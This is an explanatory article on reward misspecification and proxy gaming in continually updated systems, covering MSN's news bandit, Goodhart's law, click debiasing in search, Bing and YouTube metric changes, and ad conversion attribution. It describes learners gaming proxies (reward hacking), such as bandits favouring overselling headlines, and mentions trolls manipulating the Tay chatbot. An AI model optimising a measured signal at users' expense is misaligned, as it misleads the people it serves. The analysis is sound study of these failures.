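# Reward misspecification and proxy gaming in systems that learn continuously from user feedback

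## How a system learns from feedback, and how the feedback can mislead it

Search engines, advertising exchanges, news pages and social feeds choose what to show people, and many use people's reactions to choose what to show next. An *online learning system* is one that its operator updates repeatedly, whether every few seconds or every few weeks, using feedback on its recent outputs. The feedback is mostly a by-product of ordinary use, such as clicks, purchases, minutes of viewing, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Observed use of this kind is usually called *engagement*.

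An operator's *intended goal* might be readers who are glad they opened an article, or customers who keep what they bought. These outcomes are slow to measure or are never measured, so the operator trains the system on a *proxy*, a measured signal, such as clicks, that stands in for the goal. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward a system trains on and the intended goal. When there is a mismatch, the system often finds a loophole that raises the proxy without serving the goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls this *proxy gaming*. Outsiders can game a proxy too, but when the learner itself does it, AI researchers usually call it *reward hacking*, a term that some of them have since defined formally.

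### One turn of the loop

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives one of the fullest public descriptions of a system that learns from user feedback. The system is Microsoft's Decision Service, which from early 2016 chose news stories for the tens of millions of users of the MSN homepage. It runs in a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy.

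When a reader opens the MSN page, the system receives some context, such as the reader's location and, for people who have logged in, their age and the topics they clicked on before. Editors have already picked a few dozen articles, and the system chooses which one takes the top slot. As it chooses, it records the context, the article and the probability with which it chose that article. If the reader clicks within ten minutes, the browser sends a message back and the system adds it to the record. Otherwise, the system enters a default value. In the simplest coding, a click is worth 1 and no click is worth 0. This step turns the reader's reaction into a reward. A reader who learned everything from the headline and left content gets the same 0 as one who left annoyed. The learning program adjusts its model to fit the new records, and every five minutes an updated copy goes out to MSN's servers,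 which slightly changes the page that later readers see.

The learner adjusts a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its output in each situation. It can do this in two broad ways. In batch retraining, engineers collect a day's or a month's records, fit a new model to them and replace the old one. In event-by-event updating, the program adjusts the existing model slightly after each record and never starts over. MSN's system updated event by event, though it released the updated model every five minutes. Many systems fall between the two, including a coding model whose developer retrained it about every five hours. Batch retraining leaves time for someone to inspect the new model before release. Event-by-event updating responds to new data sooner, but most such algorithms make smaller and smaller adjustments as records accumulate, so they gradually stop responding. Microsoft's engineers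 dealt with this by resetting the size of the adjustments every day.

*On-policy data* is feedback on outputs from the same version of the system that is being trained. MSN's data was slightly off-policy because, with a ten-minute wait and a five-minute release cycle, each record described the choice of a model about two releases old. The logged probability lets the learner correct for that.

### How a bandit chooses

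The algorithm in such a loop is often a *bandit*, a learner that repeatedly picks one option, sees feedback on that option only, and balances trying other options against using the best one so far. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a standard example, in which each headline is an arm (an option), each visitor is a round, and a click is the reward.

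The site never finds out what a visitor would have done with the other headline, so a learner that always shows the current favourite never gathers evidence that another is better. The simplest remedy, epsilon-greedy, picks a headline at random with some small probability, epsilon, and otherwise shows the best performer. MSN set epsilon at 33%, which is high. In the textbook version, epsilon shrinks over time because there is less left to learn. Theorists score a bandit by its *regret*, which is the reward it would have collected by always showing the best option minus the expected reward from the options it actually showed. A contextual bandit also uses information about each visitor, and looks for the best policy instead of a single best headline.

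Suppose a site has two headlines for the same story, and 6% of viewers click headline A while 4% click headline B. With epsilon at 10% and A in the lead, the site shows A 95% of the time. Over 100,000 impressions, the log then holds about 5,700 clicks on A and 200 on B, which greatly exaggerates A's advantage. Dividing each total by the probability of showing that headline corrects the distortion. The results are 5,700 / 0.95 = 6,000 and 200 / 0.05 = 4,000, which are 6% and 4% of the impressions and match the true click rates. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring. Agarwal and colleagues explain that an engineer can use it to estimate from old records how a policy that nobody has run would have performed, provided that the old policy gave every relevant option some chance.

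A bandit algorithm with a decent exploration rule and clean records will find the headline that gets the most clicks, with mathematical guarantees on how many clicks it loses while learning.

### What the clicks leave out

The log doesn't record whether readers are satisfied. In this invented but plausible example, 30% of people who click A are satisfied with the article, compared with 80% of those who click B, because A promises more than the story delivers. Per 100,000 impressions, A produces 6,000 clicks and 1,800 satisfied readers, while B produces 4,000 clicks and 3,200 satisfied readers. The bandit settles on A, so the site ends up with 1,400 fewer satisfied readers than it would with B, or 1.4% of everyone who sees the page.

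More data makes this problem worse. The data measure only clicks, and A really does get more of them, so a larger sample makes A more likely to come out ahead. After 100 showings of each headline, the sample is noisy enough that B will be level or ahead on clicks roughly three times in ten. After 1,000 showings of each, that happens about 2% of the time, and after 10,000, less than once in a billion.

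The click rate and the share of satisfied readers move in opposite directions during the experiment. At the start, when the bandit shows each headline half the time, 5% of viewers click and 2.5% end up satisfied. As the bandit explores less, the click rate rises to 6% and the satisfied share falls to 1.8%. Average regret falls towards zero when measured in clicks, but rises towards 1.4 per hundred impressions when measured in satisfied readers. An engineer who tracked only clicks would therefore conclude that the system was converging well.

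Clicks can still be a good proxy. If 54% of A's clickers were satisfied instead of 30%, A would be the right choice by satisfaction as well as by clicks, because its lead in clicks would outweigh its weaker article. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper without new experiments on language models, illustrates the general point with a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value of this proxy is wrong, but it ranks all the options correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. Whether a proxy's errors do harm depends on whether they favour the options that the learner is inclined to pick.

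Microsoft tested the bandit on MSN with an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. In one segment of the page, the bandit raised the click rate by more than 25% over the editors' ordering in two weeks, while sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks matched longer-term goals "in this case". The results are decent evidence for this, but session counts also measure engagement, and a reader can come back often to a site that annoys them.

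### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, argued in an article on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Central banks in several countries had targeted a measure of the money supply because it had tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. The version people usually quote, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who credited the idea to Keith Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audits of British universities.

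Strathern's wording is catchier but explains less about why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, two of which require no ill will. *Regressional* Goodhart follows from any imperfect correlation. If basketball players are chosen by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), some of the tallest will be mediocre. Likewise, the headline that gets the most clicks out of fifty does so partly because it is good and partly because it oversells. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Clicks may track quality well among the headlines that editors normally write, but stop doing so among those that a system finds by trying thousands of variants. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because ordinary cases give no warning of it.

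The harm depends on how the mismatch between the measure and the goal is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails are the dangerous case. If most options oversell a little and a handful oversell enormously, selecting hard on the measure mostly picks that handful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier paper's simplifying assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and find that when both have light tails, the dependence does not change the nature of the effect. These are results about limits, and a click rate cannot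 exceed 100%, so they are only a guide to intuition for headlines.

### Four routes to failure

Goodhart's law describes a symptom. Repairing a particular system requires knowing where the fault arose, and it can arise in at least four places.

**The proxy omits something that matters.** In the example of headlines A and B, everyone behaves honestly, the records are accurate, and the learner does what its designers built it to do.

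**The learner changes the people who give the feedback.** So far, the example has used fixed click rates of 6% and 4%. But readers who see overselling headlines for months may come to expect them and skip a sober one they would once have opened, so that B's click rate falls to 3%. Others may give up on the site, and their reactions would no longer appear in the log. In both cases, the new data would seem to confirm that A was the right choice. Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger claim that people on social media sometimes develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs after repeated recommendations. That claim is causal, and logs alone cannot show whether it is true.

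**Outsiders manufacture feedback.** In 1902, according to the same overview, French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for rat tails, and soon tailless rats were running around the city, because rats left alive could breed and supply more tails. Clicks are even easier to produce. Suppose a third headline, C, has drawn 100 clicks in 10,000 showings. If 600 automated visitors each see C once and click on it, its click rate rises from 1% to 6.6%, past A's, and the bandit will start serving C to real people. Outsiders may also have motives other than money. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, promising that it would get smarter as people talked to it, and trolls got it to write hateful tweets in under 24 hours.

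**The data pipeline drops or mislabels outcomes.** Here the proxy could be perfect and the users sincere, and the learner would still go wrong, because what reaches it is not what happened. Agarwal and colleagues had met several such faults in practice and measured their effect. They took a day of MSN data, picked 80% of it at random for training, damaged that part in one specific way, trained a policy on it, and compared the performance that training predicted with the performance on the remaining 20%. With clean data the two figures agreed to within 5%. The damage looked like this:

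| Fault introduced into the training data | Gap between predicted and actual performance |
|---|---|
| Some readers' browsing history replaced with default values | 1.2 times |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive before all others | 1.3 times |
| Readers' demographic details deleted | 2.4 times |
| In 10% of records, an editor's override logged as the system's own choice | 3.0 times |
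| The system's choice included by accident among the inputs | 8.7 times |

In the override case, MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story into the top slot, and a typical system would log that story with the probability of whichever story the algorithm had picked. Each record looks fine on its own. The ten-minute wait is there to prevent the fault in the second row. Without it, an article that draws instant clicks gets credit before slower ones can, which gives clickbait a temporary advantage unrelated to its eventual click rate. The wait also has a drawback, because a click in the eleventh minute is recorded as no click.

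The routes combine. For example, the first contributes to the third when a publisher learns that clicks alone decide placement and so has a reason to write headlines like A.

### What continual updating adds

A model trained once on a bad proxy stays wrong in the same way, but an online learning system's outputs also determine what data it can learn from next. The simplest result is lock-in. Imagine a bandit that tries each headline 100 times and never explores again. By bad luck, A draws 3 clicks and B draws 5. The system then shows only B, whose record settles near its true 4%, while A's stays at 3% because nobody sees it. The mistake suits the readers in this case, but only by luck. Exploration reduces lock-in without removing it. Even at MSN's generous setting, with thirty candidate articles, each one out of favour gets about 1% of the showings, so evidence in its favour accumulates much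 more slowly than evidence about the favourite.

Errors compound in the same way. Wahi calls this process amplification. A scoring mistake that was rare among a system's original outputs becomes common because each round of optimisation keeps more of whatever scored well. This can happen even if the system has no representation of the flaw. If one headline in a hundred badly oversells its story, the average reader is hardly affected, but after a few rounds of selection on clicks, such headlines may be most of what that reader sees.

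The operator also cannot rely on a fixed test set, the usual safeguard in machine learning. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), discussing language-model benchmarks, argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show how a model will do once the distribution shifts. In the MSN data, a policy trained on one day's records and not updated earned 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy on the second day, and 46% on the third. Those figures come from a single three-day stretch on a news page, where the articles themselves turn over, and a policy for a shop or a search engine presumably goes out of date more slowly. But any such system also causes some of the shift by influencing its users, so a test set saved in January would not reflect how readers behave after six months with later policies.

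The same speed is also the main attraction. In a replay of one day's MSN traffic, the learner overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, about a minute's worth at a thousand requests a second. Operators can return to an earlier model when a release goes wrong. If the reward turns out to be badly chosen, engineers can retrain on the stored records with a different one and deploy a corrected policy the same day, as long as the logs include the better signal. The Decision Service could also compare policies while they ran, producing estimates within about ten seconds, and its builders proposed using these estimates to withdraw a failing policy automatically.

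But those comparisons use the logged reward. On such a dashboard, headline A scores 50% higher than headline B, with a margin of error that narrows every hour. If an editor manually put B in the top slot, an automatic safeguard of this kind would put A back.

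## From clicks to watch time, 2000 to 2016

Search engines were among the first systems to train on clicks at large scale, and much of the attraction was that clicks cost almost nothing. The established way to teach a program to rank web pages was to pay assessors to grade how well each page answered a query. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) describe the drawbacks of this method in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. Large web search companies could afford assessors, but nobody could hire them to grade search results in a private email archive. An assessor also has to guess whether a stranger who typed "mercury" meant the planet or the metal. Clicks come from the person who knows what the query meant, and they arrive within seconds.

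### Position bias

A result at the top of the page gets more clicks partly because more people look at it. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) describes this *position bias* as the tendency of higher results to attract clicks even when they are not the most relevant. A learner that treats every click as evidence of relevance will mostly confirm the order it started with, which is another form of lock-in.

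One early remedy was to treat clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the third is probably better than either. Joachims and colleagues note that such comparisons are accurate but always place a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one, so a learner trained on them tends to reverse the ranking.

The more principled remedy is a version of the inverse propensity scoring that corrected the headline experiment. It starts from a simple model in which a person clicks a result only if they look at it and find it relevant:

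P(click) = P(looks at that position) × P(finds the result relevant)

Suppose 1,000 people enter the same query. Result A ranks first and is relevant to 30% of them, while result B ranks fourth and is relevant to 60%. A common assumption is that the share of people who look at a position is (1/rank)^η, where η (eta) sets how steeply attention falls with rank. With η at 1, everyone looks at A and a quarter look at B. A then gets 300 clicks and B gets 150, which makes A look twice as good. Dividing each count by the share who looked gives 300 / 1 = 300 and 150 / 0.25 = 600, the number of people to whom each result was relevant.

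Joachims and colleagues prove that this works on average. If a relevant result has probability p of being seen, it is clicked with probability p and each click counts for 1/p, so it contributes 1 on average. As with the headlines, every relevant result must have some chance of being seen. A method built on this correction substantially improved results on a working search engine.

The probability p is hard to find. MSN's news system logged the probability with which it chose each story, but no search log records whether a person looked at the fourth result. Joachims and colleagues estimated p with a small experiment that moved results from lower positions to the top at random. If the same page gets four times as many clicks at the top as in fourth place, about a quarter of the people who look at the top result also look at the fourth. An error in p distorts the ranking. If half of the searchers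 had looked at B, its 150 clicks would mean that it was relevant to 300 people, no more than A, and the correction above would have overrated it by a factor of two.

Real weights can increase much less down the page than the ones in this example. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports the weights one team used on data from a commercial search engine, where a click in tenth place counted 2.51 times as much as a click in first. With η at 1 it would count ten times as much, so the team's figure corresponds to an η of about 0.4. The team had first tried a standard method that estimates relevance and viewing probabilities together, but the viewing probabilities it got did not fall steadily down the page. It suspected that other distortions had affected the clicks, including the way results looked on the page, invalid clicks and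 deliberate attacks. It then switched to fixed weights, calculated from the click rates at each position and scaled with an adjustable parameter. Those click rates also partly reflect the fact that better results tend to sit higher, so the weights are only a rough measure of where people look.

### Why clickbait survives the correction

The basic method assumes that a click shows a document is relevant. In the model described in *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), a person who looks at a document clicks if they judge it relevant and moves on if they don't. But people judge relevance from a title and perhaps a picture, before opening the document, so a title that oversells still gets the click, as headline A did.

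Perfect correction for position would therefore recover the share of people who would click a result if they noticed it. This share is a better measure than the raw click rate, but a misleading title raises it. The correction can even help clickbait, because a deceptive result in fourth place with 150 clicks gets credit for 600, just as B did. To catch such titles, an operator needed evidence about what happened after the click.

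### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Users' responses to bad results can also raise the metrics used to measure success. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. At the time, Bing's executives had two top-level goals, share of all searches and revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them.

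Queries rose because people who don't find what they need try again with different words. The bug had damaged the ordinary results but not the advertisements beside them, so the ads became relatively more useful and people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until customers go elsewhere.

In this case the optimiser was the company itself. A business that runs thousands of A/B tests and keeps whatever wins is optimising the metric that decides the winner, much as a bandit algorithm optimises clicks. The bug was easy to recognise because the results were plainly bad. A plausible new ranking model that made results slightly worse could have raised the same two metrics a little, and the team might well have released it.

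To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke the query count into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare versions in an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many people see each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, since it may rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. Bing instead wanted to increase sessions per user, because it reasoned that satisfied people come back more often, and this metric became a key component of the criterion by which it judged experiments.

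A hypothetical example shows why users, sessions per user and queries per session need to be measured separately. If 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries in each, Bing handles 20,000 queries. If a fault raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000 as long as users keep having ten sessions a month. If irritated users later cut back to eight sessions, the total falls to 17,600, even if none of them stops using Bing.

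The Bing paper reminded Linden (2012), a former Amazon employee, of the company's similar experience with pop-up ads. The ads won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until Amazon could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and its own revenue.

A jump in revenue can also come from an improvement to the product. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 book by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu that shares the paper's main title, describes a new layout for Bing's ad titles that raised revenue enough to set off an automatic alert within hours. Such alerts usually point to a bug, but this gain was real. It came to 12% of revenue, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. The bug would have beaten the new layout by a wide margin on revenue alone. Bing could tell the two apart because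 it weighed revenue against sessions per user and several other measures, as the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, explains.

Sessions per user is still a proxy, because someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session. The measure works best when people can easily leave for a competitor, as Bing's users could. For a service with no close substitute, or one that people open out of habit, frequent return visits are weaker evidence of satisfaction.

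### YouTube stops maximising views

YouTube had a similar problem in its live recommendations, where the learning algorithm itself was the cause. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team trained the system to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But users were hopping quickly from one video to the next, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with him. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. Each wrong video counted as a view, so the system recorded five successes when a person needed five attempts to find the fight, just as Bing's struggling users had added queries.

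On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20%. Some creators called to complain that the site was broken, including one who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. In October the company extended the change to search. Search rankings had previously depended mainly on hits and likes, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012).

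Accounts of the immediate effect disagree. Business Insider repeats a claim that average viewing rose to four minutes from one minute a year earlier. In 2012, Softpedia gave 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January and 2.96 in March 2011, so the average probably rose by about one minute, not from one minute. It is less clear whether total viewing time rose. YouTube announced in August 2012 that it had increased immediately, whereas Softpedia thought it had fallen. A 20% drop in views combined with a rise from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes would mean about 7% less viewing, but the published figures may cover different months and different groups of viewers. It seems safe to conclude that people abandoned fewer videos.

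In its announcement, YouTube treated extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It targeted the length of the whole viewing session, so creators did not benefit from shortening a video to raise the percentage of it that people watched. YouTube also had a financial reason to prefer watch time, since longer viewing left more room for ads.

### How a click model learns to predict watch time

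Four years later, YouTube's engineers published a method for training on watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a two-stage system. One neural network picks a small set of candidate videos for each viewer, and another ranks them using a modified form of logistic regression.

Ordinary logistic regression predicts the probability p that a viewer clicks on a video they are shown. It computes a score s and sets the odds, p / (1 − p), equal to e^s. The modified version changes how much each training example counts. An impression (one showing of a video to one viewer) that led to no click has a weight of 1, while one that led to a click has a weight equal to the time the viewer then spent watching. Directly predicting minutes watched is awkward because most impressions lead to no viewing and a few lead to hours of it.

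With these weights, the odds that the model learns are close to the expected watch time per impression. srome, in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, works through the reasoning formally, but the simplest case shows the idea. Take N impressions that look identical to the model, of which k led to clicks, with T minutes of viewing in total. Training chooses the p that maximises

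T log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

The T is there because the clicked impressions carry their minutes as weights, and these add up to T. Setting the derivative to zero gives T / p = (N − k) / (1 − p), which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = T / (N − k)

YouTube wanted T / N, the average watch time per impression. The learned odds differ only because their denominator excludes clicked impressions. If c is the click rate, k / N, the odds equal the average watch time divided by (1 − c). When c is small, this is roughly the average multiplied by (1 + c), so a 4% click rate produces an error of about 4%. The system therefore ranks videos by e^s, without calculating the probability.

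Here is the calculation for two invented videos, one with a deceptive thumbnail and one with an honest thumbnail, each shown 1,000 times:

| | Deceptive thumbnail | Honest thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60 | 40 |
| Average viewing after a click | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Actual watch time per impression | 30 / 1,000 = 0.030 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.200 |
| Learned odds | 30 / 940 = 0.032 | 200 / 960 = 0.208 |

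A system that ranked by clicks would put the deceptive video first, but the weighted model scores the honest one more than six times as high. The approximation still slightly favours clicks, because its error grows with the click rate. The error is negligible at click rates of a few per cent, but a video that half of viewers clicked on would score double its true watch time.

### Time spent and value

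Watch time dealt with deceptive thumbnails because people leave a video soon after realising it isn't what they wanted. It is much less informative about videos that they keep watching. If a three-minute tutorial helps someone fix a tap, it is credited with three minutes, while a rambling version that the same person watches for twelve minutes is credited with four times as much. The weight of a clicked impression also doesn't depend on whether the viewer was later glad to have watched.

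YouTube pursued a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. According to Fortune (2019), the emphasis on watch time drew criticism from inside and outside the company, which by 2019 had a new measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. In a 2021 post on the YouTube blog, Goodrow acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal" and gave the example of his own late nights watching random videos. He explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

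Some of the problems with watch time may have come from measuring it over too short a period. Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is right, those videos held people's attention in the moment but slightly reduced their viewing overall, and a system that counted watch time over months might have demoted them without a separate rule. The figure is YouTube's own, and the post doesn't describe how the company measured it.

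YouTube's Help pages in 2026 list two goals for the recommendation system, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The system still uses clicks and viewing time among its signals, but the company does not publish the weight of each signal. Goodrow defended the same position under oath in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over whether Meta and YouTube had built addictive products. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told the jury (The Straits Times, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*). In March the jury found both companies negligent (CBS News, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*), and both have appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The verdict concerned the design of the products as a whole, so it doesn't establish what the ranking model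 optimises.

Each new proxy in this period fixed a visible fault in the one before it. Weighting clicks by position corrected for where people look, sessions per user revealed the harm done by bad search results, and ranking by watch time demoted videos that people abandoned. Engineers could make these fixes with data they already had or could easily collect. That data didn't show whether people regretted the time they spent watching, so YouTube had to ask them. Satisfaction ratings don't measure accuracy, however. As Goodrow points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also relies on trained human evaluators who work from written guidelines, much like the paid assessors whom clicks had replaced.

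## Conversions as a training signal in advertising, since 2010

A *conversion* is an action that an advertiser wants people to take after seeing an ad, such as making a purchase, signing up or sending an enquiry. Conversions are closer to an advertiser's goal than clicks or viewing time, and during the 2010s advertising platforms increasingly trained their systems on them. But advertisers want ads to produce extra sales to real customers, and conversion logs also include sales that would have happened anyway and sometimes fake enquiries. The logs also omit sales that haven't happened yet.

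### How automated bidding works

In an ad auction, advertisers bid for the chance to show an ad to one person at one moment. There are far too many auctions for anyone to set each bid by hand. By Google's count, more than 80% of its advertisers used automated bidding by spring 2021, and Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, a guide from that year, explains the method in outline. The advertiser names a target cost per conversion. For each auction, Google's Smart Bidding service predicts how likely a click is to lead to a conversion, using signals such as the search query, the time of day and the person's device and location. The guide gives no exact formula, but the basic calculation is roughly

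bid per click = predicted conversion rate × target cost per conversion

If 5% of clicks convert and the advertiser will pay $40 per conversion, a click is worth $2. The service retrains constantly on new data, so today's conversions affect tomorrow's bids.

To retrain, the platform must decide which ad gets credit for each conversion, a step called *attribution*. A simple rule credits the last ad the person clicked, if the conversion falls within a set window. Advertisers on Google can set that window from 2 hours to 90 days, according to Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*. Some rules don't require a click. Google's *About Smart Bidding*, a help page current in 2026, explains that ten seconds of viewing a video ad counts as leading to a website conversion if the conversion follows within three days.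 Such rules establish only that the ad came before the conversion, so the credited ad may not have caused it.

### Sales the ad did not cause

Suppose an advertiser can show an ad to 1,000 likely buyers, who already know the shop, and to 1,000 strangers. Of the likely buyers, 100 will buy without the ad and 102 with it. Of the strangers, 10 will buy without the ad and 20 with it. Assume the ad gets credit for every sale to someone who saw it, and the advertiser bids and pays $10 per credited sale.

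| | Likely buyers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales without the ad | 100 | 10 |
| Sales with the ad (all attributed to it) | 102 | 20 |
| Sales the ad causes | 2 | 10 |
| Bid per person | $1.02 | $0.20 |
| Cost per sale caused | $510 | $20 |

A bidder trained on attributed sales pays five times as much for a likely buyer as for a stranger, although the ad has five times as much effect on strangers. The advertiser spends $1,220, and its reports show 122 sales at an ad cost of $10 each, exactly on target. The ad caused only 12 of those sales, so the advertiser spent about $102 for each one it caused.

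The bidder correctly predicts how likely people are to buy after seeing the ad, but the advertiser needs to know how much the ad raises that probability, which is its *incremental* effect:

incremental effect = P(buys if shown the ad) − P(buys if not shown the ad)

The training data doesn't show how often people buy without seeing an ad, because no ad gets credit for those sales. If the bidder were a bandit algorithm, the option "show nothing" would always appear to earn zero.

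The signals that best predict a sale can make this worse. In Google's example, a clothing retailer's bids may change when a person has put a product in their basket within the last week. That person is more likely than most to buy, but also more likely to buy without another ad.

Attribution does little harm when hardly anyone would buy without the ad, as with an unknown brand. It ranks people correctly if the ad raises everyone's chance of buying by the same proportion, although the bids will be too high. In the example, it ranks the two groups incorrectly because the ad raises sales by 2% in one and by 100% in the other.

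### Experiments at eBay and Facebook

eBay turned out to be paying heavily for likely buyers. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of field experiments on the company's search ads. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for queries that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Unpaid search results recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. People who typed "ebay" were already on their way there, and without the ad they clicked on the ordinary link.

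Ads on other queries were a harder case, because someone searching for a product may not have eBay in mind. eBay switched these ads off in about 30% of US regions for 60 days and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. Sales fell by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from chance. Blake and colleagues put the average return on the ads at −63%, so a dollar of spending brought back about 37 cents. A regression of sales on ad spending, even with controls for date and region, had given a return of more than 1,600%.

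eBay's ads influenced new and infrequent users, but most of the money was spent on frequent users, whose purchases the ads didn't affect. The experiments measured short-term sales. Because eBay was very well known, a small company might get quite different results.

An advertiser that doesn't want to run an experiment might compare people who saw its ad with similar people who didn't. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) checked this approach against 12 randomised trials of US ads at Facebook, with 435 million observations of users. In a later version with 15 trials, they found that matching and regression overestimated how well the ads worked. In half of the trials, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Two of the 2016 researchers worked at Facebook, though the result does not make advertising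 look more effective.

Part of the difficulty comes from the ad delivery system, which targets people who are likely to convert, using signals that an analyst may not have. People who saw an ad therefore differ from those who didn't in ways that demographic data can't fully capture. Improving the system's predictions can make comparisons between the two groups less reliable.

### Measuring and bidding on the difference

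The most direct remedy is a *lift test*, an A/B test that withholds the ad from one group of eligible people. Many firms avoid these tests. In slides about the Facebook research, Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) explain that advertising platforms had technical limitations, the tests looked expensive, and observational methods seemed to make them unnecessary. Some of the expense came from giving up chances to advertise and showing the control group public-service ads instead.

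Lift tests also need many people when the effect is small. In the example, an advertiser would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the ad's effect on strangers at the usual 5% significance level, and about 356,000 in each group to detect its effect on likely buyers. It is therefore hardest to prove that an ad has almost no effect on likely buyers, the people on whom the bidder spends most. The result also depends on when the test ends. If an ad leads someone to buy on Monday instead of Friday, a test that ends on Wednesday counts an extra sale, while one that ends on Sunday counts none.

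A lift test usually produces an average for a whole campaign, whereas a bidder needs an estimate for each auction. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) proposes to build randomisation into the bidding and to train on the differences it creates. In its simplest form, this kind of estimate divides one difference by another:

effect of seeing the ad = difference in purchase rate / difference in share who saw the ad

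Suppose the system bids for a random 10,000 people and shows the ad to half of them, and doesn't bid for another 10,000. If 300 people in the first group buy and 250 in the second, the purchase rates differ by 0.5 percentage points. Dividing by one half, the share of the first group who saw the ad, gives an effect of 1 percentage point, or one extra sale per hundred people who saw it. The proposed method also estimates how the effect varies between people and over time.

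These estimates are noisy. With 20,000 people, the margin of error on the 50 extra sales is about plus or minus 45, and splitting the sample by device or location makes the error larger relative to the estimate. The system must also keep randomising as customers and competitors change, which loses some sales. It also needs support from people whose reports will look worse. If the advertiser in the example stopped bidding for likely buyers, it would save $1,020 and lose only 2 of the 12 sales its ad causes, but its attributed sales would fall from 122 to 20. A marketing manager judged on attributed sales would have little reason to make that change.

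### Conversions that arrive late

A sale can take up to a month to follow an ad, as Olivier Chapelle notes in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). This delay would hardly affect a model trained once on last year's clicks, since those customers have had time to buy. A continually updated model always has many recent clicks in its data, and it has to label them before all their outcomes are known.

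A takeaway service and a travel agent might both convert 4% of their ad clicks, but takeaway customers order within the hour, while the travel agent's customers take five days on average. If the travel agent's delays follow an exponential distribution, only 18% of its bookings arrive within a day. A system that trains on day-old clicks and counts those without a conversion as failures will estimate conversion rates of 4% and 0.7%, and will bid less than a fifth of what the travel agent's clicks are worth. The travel agent then loses auctions it should have won. The remaining bookings arrive over the following weeks, but the bias persists because each new click is also counted as a failure at first.

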